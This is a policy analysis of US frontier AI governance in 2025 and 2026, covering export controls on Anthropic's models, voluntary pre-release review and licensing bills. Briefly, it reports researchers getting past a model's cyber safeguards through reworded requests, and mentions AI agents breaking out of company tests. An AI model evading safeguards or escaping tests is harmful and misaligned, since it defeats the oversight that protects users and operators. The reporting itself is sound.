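The AI Diffusion Rule took effect the day the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until May 15, 2025. Two days before then, the BIS release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced that they would not have to comply. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and insulted dozens of friendly countries by placing them in a second tier. Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler ordered enforcement staff to ignore the rule, and BIS promised to formally repeal it and write a replacement.

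A year later BIS had not completed the repeal. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the matter at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. GAO noted in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026) that the web version of the 2025 announcement used the word "announced" for the rescission, while the PDF used "initiated". Commerce told GAO that "initiated" was correct because it had only begun the process, and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the process ended. GAO was not aware of any further steps by Commerce.

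The rule remained legally in force after Commerce stopped enforcing it in May 2025, although many accounts describe it as rescinded. GAO added that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. GAO's finding did not restart enforcement, and Pillsbury advised its clients that companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take with the rule. A later administration could in principle enforce the weights control without writing a new one.

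### Mythos and the cancelled signing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. The company gave access only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers did. Officials reportedly vetoed some of Anthropic's plans to add more organizations, which would make this an early case of the administration deciding who could use a model.

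Mythos changed the debate inside the White House. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department worries about attacks on banks, became an influential advocate of taking frontier models seriously. Anthropic later wrote that it had worked closely with officials on the new approach since about the third week of April. By May 20 officials had an order ready, and the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign it the next afternoon.

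The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, had telephoned the president that morning without telling other officials. Sacks reportedly passed on a fear in the industry that a voluntary review could become de facto licensing.

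Under the draft, developers could choose to give the government up to 90 days with a new model before its release, and the text stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But 90 days is a long time in this industry. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in about three months. If developers had submitted all six for review and officials had taken the full 90 days on each, officials would have been reviewing about six models at any one time, compared with about two under a 30-day limit.

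Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's own movement had urged him to make testing mandatory.

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought that opposing the order was self-defeating. They argued that without a settled procedure, officials would still get access to models through private channels, and a White House facing a sudden AI threat would improvise and overreach. They published this on May 26, and on June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off its customers.

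### The order of June 2

Trump signed the order on June 2, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, found two notable changes from the draft. The signed order shortened the review period from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult.

Much of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, is about the government's own defenses. Agencies had 30 days to strengthen their networks, and the Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse for companies and officials to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for new models.

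If Alder took part, it would first ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model" under the National Security Agency's classified test. If it did, Alder could give the government access for up to 30 days. Alder would then work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which would get the model before its public release and use it to strengthen their security.

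The 30-day limit applies only to the period before Alder gives the model to the trusted partners. The order does not limit how long those partners may have exclusive access, and it sets no deadline for deciding whether the model is covered. Alder could therefore wait much longer than a month between first approaching the government and releasing the model publicly, even if everyone complies with the order.

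The administration's defenders most often cite the promise in section 3(c) that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents an official from relying on section 3 to demand a license, but not from relying on another law, and section 5 leaves all existing agency powers intact. Section 5 also rules out any right that a company could enforce in court, so Alder could not sue the government for breaking the promise.

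### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to Glasswing partners.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

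#### What had alarmed the government

The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They worded their requests so that the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic tested how much an attacker would gain from this. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reports that every model the company tried could write the same exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, and officials and Amazon had the report, so they could repeat the test.

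That evidence is strong on the particular flaws in the report but weaker on whether the government had reason to worry, because a technique that gets past safeguards for a trivial task might also work for a dangerous one. Anthropic answered that in thousands of hours of testing, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities. Government examiners had done some of that testing before the launch. The government has never published its reasoning, so outsiders have only the company's account.

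#### The legal basis

The government did not publish the directive either. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concluded that Commerce had most likely used an "is informed" letter under the Export Control Reform Act. In such a letter, Commerce privately tells a company that it needs a license for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. It has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. If Commerce used this power against Anthropic, it must have linked such weapons to a chatbot that finds software flaws, and nobody outside the government knows how it did so.

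The government had sent such letters before, but never one that applied to every foreigner in the world. The directive also went further than the Biden rule that the same department had refused to enforce.

| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Directive to Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| What it restricted | Sending weights abroad or to foreign persons | Any access by a foreign national |
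| Use through an app or programming interface | No new restriction | Restricted |
| The developer's own foreign staff | Permanent employees exempt | Restricted |
| Time to comply | About four months | None |
| Text | Published | Not published |

Commerce could not have achieved the same result by reviving Biden's Diffusion Rule, because that rule did not restrict ordinary customers. But the Trump administration's directive affected only one company and lasted 18 days, while the Diffusion Rule would have applied to every developer above the threshold for as long as it stayed in force.

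#### How the controls ended

Anthropic disputed the order but complied, and negotiated in private. It trained a new classifier, a small AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic reported that examiners from CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is hard to see why an emergency recall was needed.

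On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that a license was "no longer required" for exporting Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). This wording confirms that the June control was a license requirement. Fable 5 became available to the public again on July 1.

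In his letter, Lutnick linked the decision to Anthropic's promises, including one to look for security risks and deal with them before others found them, according to a DW report based on a copy seen by Reuters. The company published four commitments on the day the controls ended. It would give officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks. It would also provide staff and computing power for joint research and help write a voluntary industry standard.

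Anthropic had been cooperating with government testers for almost two years, so some of this cooperation was not new. But it agreed to do more while its two best models were off the market and the government had the power to keep them off. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

### OpenAI's limited release

While Fable was still unavailable, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. The White House offices of the national cyber director and the science adviser asked the company to limit the initial release to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

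OpenAI agreed and opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on June 26, and Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). He publicly called this bad news because the company had planned an open launch.

OpenAI's official announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, was more diplomatic. OpenAI said it was limiting access at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. It did not want such limits to become normal procedure, saying they kept good tools from users and from the people who defend computer systems. It had accepted the delay as the best way to reach a broad release within weeks, while officials worked out a repeatable process under the June order. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI presented its case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

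In OpenAI's tests, Sol was the company's best model yet at cyber tasks. When tested on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI judged that Sol fell short of the company's highest danger level for cyber abilities.

Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the limits covered all three models. OpenAI said Terra roughly matched GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, at half the price. Luna cost even less. The government's concern about Sol is understandable, but holding back Terra would do little for security if it is no better than a model already on the market. OpenAI may have found it simpler to launch the three together, and the public record does not show whether officials asked specifically about the smaller ones.

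According to the Center for American Progress, the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called "the green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on July 8. The model had spent 12 days in limited release.

### The August framework and the White House Accord

Both episodes happened before the voluntary framework existed. The 60 days Trump had allowed for designing it ended on August 1, and a White House official told CBS News on August 3 that it was final. The administration declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask what it contained, according to the Center for American Progress. It was still unpublished on October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions*.

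The public therefore knows the framework mainly through the June order that called for it. It makes sense to keep the cyber test's questions secret, but not the procedure. Officials could disclose how long a review lasts, who decides and what a developer can do if it disagrees, without revealing any of the test.

The administration was more open about a second voluntary arrangement. On September 29, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI. The accord's commitments are voluntary, like those Biden's White House negotiated in 2023.

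On December 3 the White House announced dates for carrying it out, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

Hiring outside auditors goes beyond the 2023 commitments, under which companies promised testing but could largely decide how to do it. The dates do not add a step where an official approves or refuses a model. The White House would need some other legal power to punish a company that failed to hire an auditor, and after June the companies knew it had at least one such power.

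### Is this de facto licensing?

The left-leaning Center for American Progress and the libertarian Cato Institute agree on little about regulation, but they reached nearly the same conclusion about the summer of 2026. The Center for American Progress argued that the administration's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. The administration was setting the standards for new models, choosing who got them early, and deciding when the public could have them. Londoño (2026) called this "a licensing system in disguise" in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, written for Cato.

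Cato opposes government approval of AI models in any form. Londoño argues that informal approval is worse than review by an agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is slow but has to give technical reasons, follow a known procedure and answer to Congress. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly fears political abuse. In its hypothetical example, officials give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refuse the other's.

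A license normally involves a legal duty to obtain it, an official power to refuse it, published criteria and some way to appeal, and these features help to test the claim.

| Measure | Legal duty | Power to refuse | Published criteria | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, if enforced | Yes, for exporting weights | Yes | Yes | To a senior Commerce official |
| Controls on Fable and Mythos | Yes, for access by foreign nationals | Yes | No | Private talks in practice |
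| Request about GPT-5.6 | No | None claimed | No | None known |
| August framework | No, according to the June order | None in the June order | No | Unknown |
| White House Accord | No | None reported | Standards due in January 2027 | None reported |

A rule amounts to licensing if companies must seek approval and the government can refuse it, whether or not the criteria and appeals make the process fair. The lack of published criteria therefore does not refute the charge of licensing, and it supports Londoño's view that companies would be better off with a formal system. Appeals are weak in export control even when everything else is public, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 law from most of the court review that other agencies face.

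By this test, the controls on Fable and Mythos were more than de facto licensing. For 18 days Anthropic was legally required to get permission, which the government could refuse. The requirement formally concerned only foreigners, but a developer that cannot tell its foreign users from its American ones has to cut off both. Because the requirement came after the release, it worked more like a product recall than a license to launch.

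GPT-5.6 is the clearest example of de facto licensing in the ordinary sense, because OpenAI waited until officials agreed to a wider launch even though no law required it to. Both think tanks explain the wait by pointing to what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, which the Center for American Progress calls an implicit threat to every later model. OpenAI said it cooperated because that was the quickest route to a broad release. These explanations are compatible, since cooperation is the quickest route only if a company that refuses might receive a letter like the one Anthropic received.

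Londoño overstates his case when he presents the Fable episode as proof that companies that refuse the supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic had taken part, giving government testers access in the weeks before the launch. The episode shows that taking part does not protect a company, which is troubling in another way, but it is little evidence of what happens to a company that refuses. The Pentagon's separate dispute with Anthropic, which it had labeled a supply chain risk in February, makes the government's motive even harder to judge.

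In reply, the administration first points to section 3(c) of Trump's order. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing and makes participation voluntary for developers. Sacks, who had helped to stop the May draft, defended the signed version. He argued that companies could fit the 30 days into their schedules without delaying a release, and that the review was meant for models with a real jump in cyber ability, not for every new version. He also did not believe that Trump would let the process turn into an FDA for AI. On this view, the action against Anthropic was an ordinary use of national security powers against a specific problem, and the government withdrew it once the company had fixed the problem.

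The last point has some force, because the controls ended quickly and nothing in the public record shows that the government has used them against another AI model. The argument from section 3(c) is much weaker, because Commerce acted under a different law ten days after Trump signed the order, and the disclaimer did not stop it. Sacks's assurance that only major advances would need review is also hard to reconcile with the limits on Terra, if officials wanted those limits.

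The evidence for de facto licensing is good for June and July 2026 but weaker for the months that followed. It consists of one recall, one delayed launch and a framework that outsiders have not seen. To tell whether a lasting system exists, outsiders would need to know whether developers have kept waiting for approval since August and whether any has released a covered model without it. The administration could settle much of this by publishing the framework.

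## What companies and senators asked for after January 2025

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked senators to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI models. In May 2025, with Trump back in office, he told a different Senate committee that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". This reversal is the best evidence that the change of administration ended the licensing proposal, because the same person took opposite positions before and after.

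The evidence that Trump's return to office changed what companies and senators asked for is weaker than it looks. OpenAI had begun to resist some regulation under Biden, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivaled OpenAI's, on the day Trump took office. Licensing proposals also returned while Trump was still president, when a senator introduced a bill in early December 2026 to license frontier models.

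### Altman's answer in May 2025

At the Senate Commerce Committee's "Winning the AI Race" hearing on May 8, 2025, chairman Ted Cruz told the four witnesses that "standards" was often a code word for regulations. He also attacked SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed in September 2024, and compared it to a motor vehicle department for AI models. The bill would have required safety plans and outside audits, but not government approval.

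Cruz then asked how harmful it would be "to winning the race" if America followed the EU and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous", according to the transcript in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (Lima-Strong, 2025).

He spent most of his explanation on other issues, warning that America could fall behind if it restricted training data more than other countries did or failed to build enough data centers and chip factories. He also worried about setting standards too early. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, addressed the question more directly and warned against "pre-approval requirements, including at state levels".

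In Lima-Strong's summary, Altman rejected proposals for developers to vet their systems before release. But Cruz had asked only about prior approval, and Altman did not tell the committee that he opposed testing.

Altman did not oppose all regulation. When Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, but added that he had become more afraid that policy could go too far. He agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulation should depend on risk. Asked whether the country needed NIST to set standards, the other three witnesses said yes, while Altman said he didn't think so, although it could help.

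### How far Altman contradicted himself

The licensing that Altman proposed in 2023 was a form of prior approval, so on the central point he did reverse himself.

In Altman's defense, Cruz asked about a heavy-handed process for AI in general, while Altman had wanted licenses only for systems above a high threshold. In *Governance of superintelligence*, also from May 2023, OpenAI's leaders warned against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar". AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power* took this to mean that weaker systems would not need licenses or audits.

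Altman could therefore have told Cruz that approval would be disastrous for ordinary AI but necessary for the most powerful models. He said only that it would be disastrous. By his own reasoning in 2023, two years of improvement in the models should have made licensing more urgent.

Smith's answer was also a reversal, since Microsoft had called for licensing highly capable models in a May 2023 policy paper. Two of the best-known corporate supporters of licensing had now abandoned it in front of the same committee, and nobody there pressed them on it. Schatz told them he didn't think anybody, even on the Democratic side, was proposing European-style preapproval. He could speak only for his committee, but his remark suggests how far the idea had fallen out of favor with Democrats as well.

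### What the companies asked the White House for

The companies had already made their requests in writing two months earlier, when the White House invited comments on its AI Action Plan.

- **OpenAI** proposed a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government, with relief from state AI laws for companies that joined. It cited DeepSeek as a sign that America's lead was narrow.
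- **Google** also wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. It asked for export controls that would do less harm to American companies, and for broad freedom to train on copyrighted material.
- **Anthropic** wanted the government to get better at testing models, foreign and domestic, for dangers to national security. It also asked for tighter export controls on chips.

None of the three asked for licenses. Their silence is poor evidence of what they believed, because they were writing to an administration that had just cancelled even a reporting requirement as too burdensome. But a new administration can end the push for an idea this way without persuading anyone, because supporters stop asking for something they cannot get.

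Google's position had changed least. In June 2023 it had already told the Commerce Department that it preferred existing regulators, with help from NIST, to a new AI department. The turn against licensing was therefore mainly a change at OpenAI and Microsoft.

### Altman's position in 2026

Altman returned to Washington in June 2026, days after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* reports that he asked lawmakers for more money for the Commerce Department's testing and more government experts on cybersecurity and biological weapons. He also urged them to reject any requirement for federal approval before release. Later that month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 launch at the government's request.

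OpenAI was willing to accept some binding duties. The main requirements in its blueprint for a federal law include evaluations for severe risks, transparency reports that outsiders can compare, and third-party audits, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute objects that these requirements rely on testing methods that do not exist yet.

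In September Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra, OpenAI's next model, before release. He told Axios the review was voluntary, "but we of course did it". He also said he had expected Congress to create a basic framework after his 2023 testimony. *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* reports that he attributed the inaction to the speed of the technology and how hard it is "to get Congress to do big things". He did not mention that he had told Congress in 2025, and again three months before the interview, not to require the approval he had once proposed.

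Altman went further that month and backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. On November 30 he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

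This resembles a licensing system without a licensing agency. In Altman's 2023 proposal, a government body would have decided whether the safeguards were good enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that AI labs would now agree on the limits among themselves. Downes (2026) dismisses the statement in a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a threshold that every leading lab accepted could slow them all down, but a lab could leave the agreement whenever it became too burdensome.

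### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

On September 29, 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the two senators behind the 2023 licensing framework, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would put the Energy Department in charge of a testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The bill would cover the hypothetical company Alder as soon as it took steps to start training its model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Alder would have to take part in the program and hand over whatever the energy secretary requested, which could include its code, training data and model weights. Until it complied, it could not sell the model, publish the weights or give anyone outside the company access. The fine for breaking these rules would be at least $1 million a day, which was the maximum in the Romney bill of 2024.

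The department would run classified tests, using attacks at least as strong as those it expected from real criminals. It would look for signs that a model might escape human control, deceive its operators, help a foreign adversary or threaten critical infrastructure. The bill also lists serious damage to civil liberties, competition and the labor market among the risks. Alder would get a formal report on the risks and its safety measures.

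The bill does not let the secretary reject a model for doing badly in testing, so Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, was wrong to describe the process as "testing and approval". Once a developer had taken part and handed over its materials, it could release a model that had failed every test.

The bill sets no deadline for finishing a test and does not define what counts as taking part, so the department could cause delays by arguing that Alder would not have complied until the testing was over. A company facing penalties of $1 million a day would probably wait rather than challenge that argument in court.

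Hawley and Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing in 2023, now asked for evidence on which to base it. Within 360 days of their bill's enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended "licensing requirements". The department would also develop options for dealing with superintelligence, up to "potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

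This retreat followed a similar one in December 2024, when Romney's group replaced its license with a veto, so the trend did not begin with Trump. The change of administration may still explain the later retreat, since Hawley needed Republican votes and Trump opposed Biden's approach.

The bill went to Cruz's committee, and LegisLetter's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, still lists that referral as the bill's latest action. Marsha Blackburn, who had led the Republican revolt against the moratorium on state AI laws, joined as a sponsor in March 2026, according to PRIA's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

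### New support in 2026

Interest grew quickly in September 2026, after AI agents broke out of several companies' tests. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned, saying that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a repost of a Reuters story, reports that leaders of some of the largest AI companies then called for slower development.

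Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes resistance from House Speaker Mike Johnson, who signaled that his chamber would not act before the election, and from Trump, who called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax in a post. In the same post, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, taking it for granted that AI companies were by then asking for regulation.

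More surprisingly, Republican majority leader John Thune was negotiating a bill with Klobuchar and Cruz that would let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Cruz was helping to draft it sixteen months after he had invited Altman to condemn prior approval. Like the veto in Romney's 2024 bill, this veto would fall short of a licensing requirement, but the difference would be small for a company whose model officials were likely to review.

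The talks had stalled by September 29, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. The next day Hawley used a hearing to call for new AI rules and promote a planned bill that would make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that his stance put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

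Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed the strictest rules. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he welcomed the biggest companies "clamoring for regulation" and suggested requiring independent monitors inside them. His MONITOR Act, introduced less than three months later, would create what Hashim, Irwin and Ford, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), call a full licensing regime, under which companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

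Hashim and colleagues compare it with two other bills. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside companies and let regulators limit how fast a developer's models improve. Most of it would take effect after 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. The July version already provided for fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026).

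| Proposal | Who would test models | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Energy Department | The developer's failure to take part |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft, September 2026 | Still in dispute | A government order, open to challenge in court |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, late 2026 | Independent organizations | A government order |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Government evaluators | An order from the commerce secretary |
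| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Independent organizations | Lack of government approval |

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. A licensing system would let Alder build a powerful model if it met the agency's conditions, whereas a ban would apply regardless of the safety measures Alder took.

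### Did Trump's return change the companies' minds?

In the fall of 2024, OpenAI accepted a mandatory federal reporting duty in its comment on Biden's proposed rule. By March 2025, it was asking for a voluntary partnership instead. Between those dates, Trump won the election and took office, and his administration made clear that it disliked Biden's rules. OpenAI needed federal help with data centers and power, so it had good reason to ask for policies the new administration favored.

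However, DeepSeek released R1 within the same few months. Americans could download the model for free, and it seemed to show that China was close behind. Altman told Cruz that America's lead was "not a huge amount of time". A company worried about China might oppose any rule that slowed it down, whoever was president.

The China explanation has two weaknesses. First, in a Washington Post article in July 2024, six months before R1, Altman was already describing AI as a contest with authoritarian governments. Second, Anthropic used R1 to argue that the government should test more models, reporting that R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons. OpenAI may therefore have cited competition with China partly because it expected Republicans to like the argument.

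Each month of waiting for a license would also have cost OpenAI far more in 2025 than in 2023. Altman told the committee that ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users, and the company had announced Stargate, a $500 billion data center project. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.* (Goldman, 2025) reports that nearly a fifth of OpenAI's staff now worked in sales, while half of those who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left by the summer of 2024.

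But licensing can also serve a company's commercial interests. Vance had accused large companies of wanting safety rules because they would keep out smaller rivals. DeepSeek may help explain why OpenAI stopped seeing that advantage, if it ever did. An American license might hold back a startup in California but would do little to stop people from downloading a Chinese model.

The companies' positions had also begun to shift before the election. On the All-In podcast in May 2024, Altman still wanted an international agency to ensure the most powerful systems were tested, but he worried about regulatory overreach. That August, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, mainly arguing that the federal government should make such rules, which is compatible with continued support for a federal license. These statements show that interest in regulation was cooling under Biden, but neither was as blunt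 as "disastrous".

The administration probably sped up a change that commercial pressure had already started. It made opposing licensing politically safe and supporting it pointless. In late 2026, Altman moved back toward binding safeguards while Trump was dismissing the danger as a hoax, which is evidence against a larger role for Trump. If the companies had simply been following the White House, they would have stayed quiet.

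OpenAI's drafts and emails from between the election and R1's release would show whether it had stopped supporting licensing before it knew how good the Chinese model was, but none are public. The company's dealings with other governments could help show how much Trump's return influenced it, since his return did not change who governed Europe. American AI companies lobbied against the EU's AI Act in early 2025, which suggests that they wanted lighter rules everywhere. But they also knew that the Trump administration would now back them against the EU, so this comparison does not rule out Trump's influence.

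OpenAI's response to Schiff's MONITOR Act would help explain its opposition in 2025 better than Altman's answer to Cruz does. Altman could reject Cruz's question because it described a heavy-handed process for all AI, whereas the bill would license only advanced models, much as Altman had once proposed. If OpenAI supports the bill against Trump's wishes, its opposition in 2025 will look more like deference to the new administration. If it opposes the bill even with Democrats in control of Congress, money and competition will be the better explanation.
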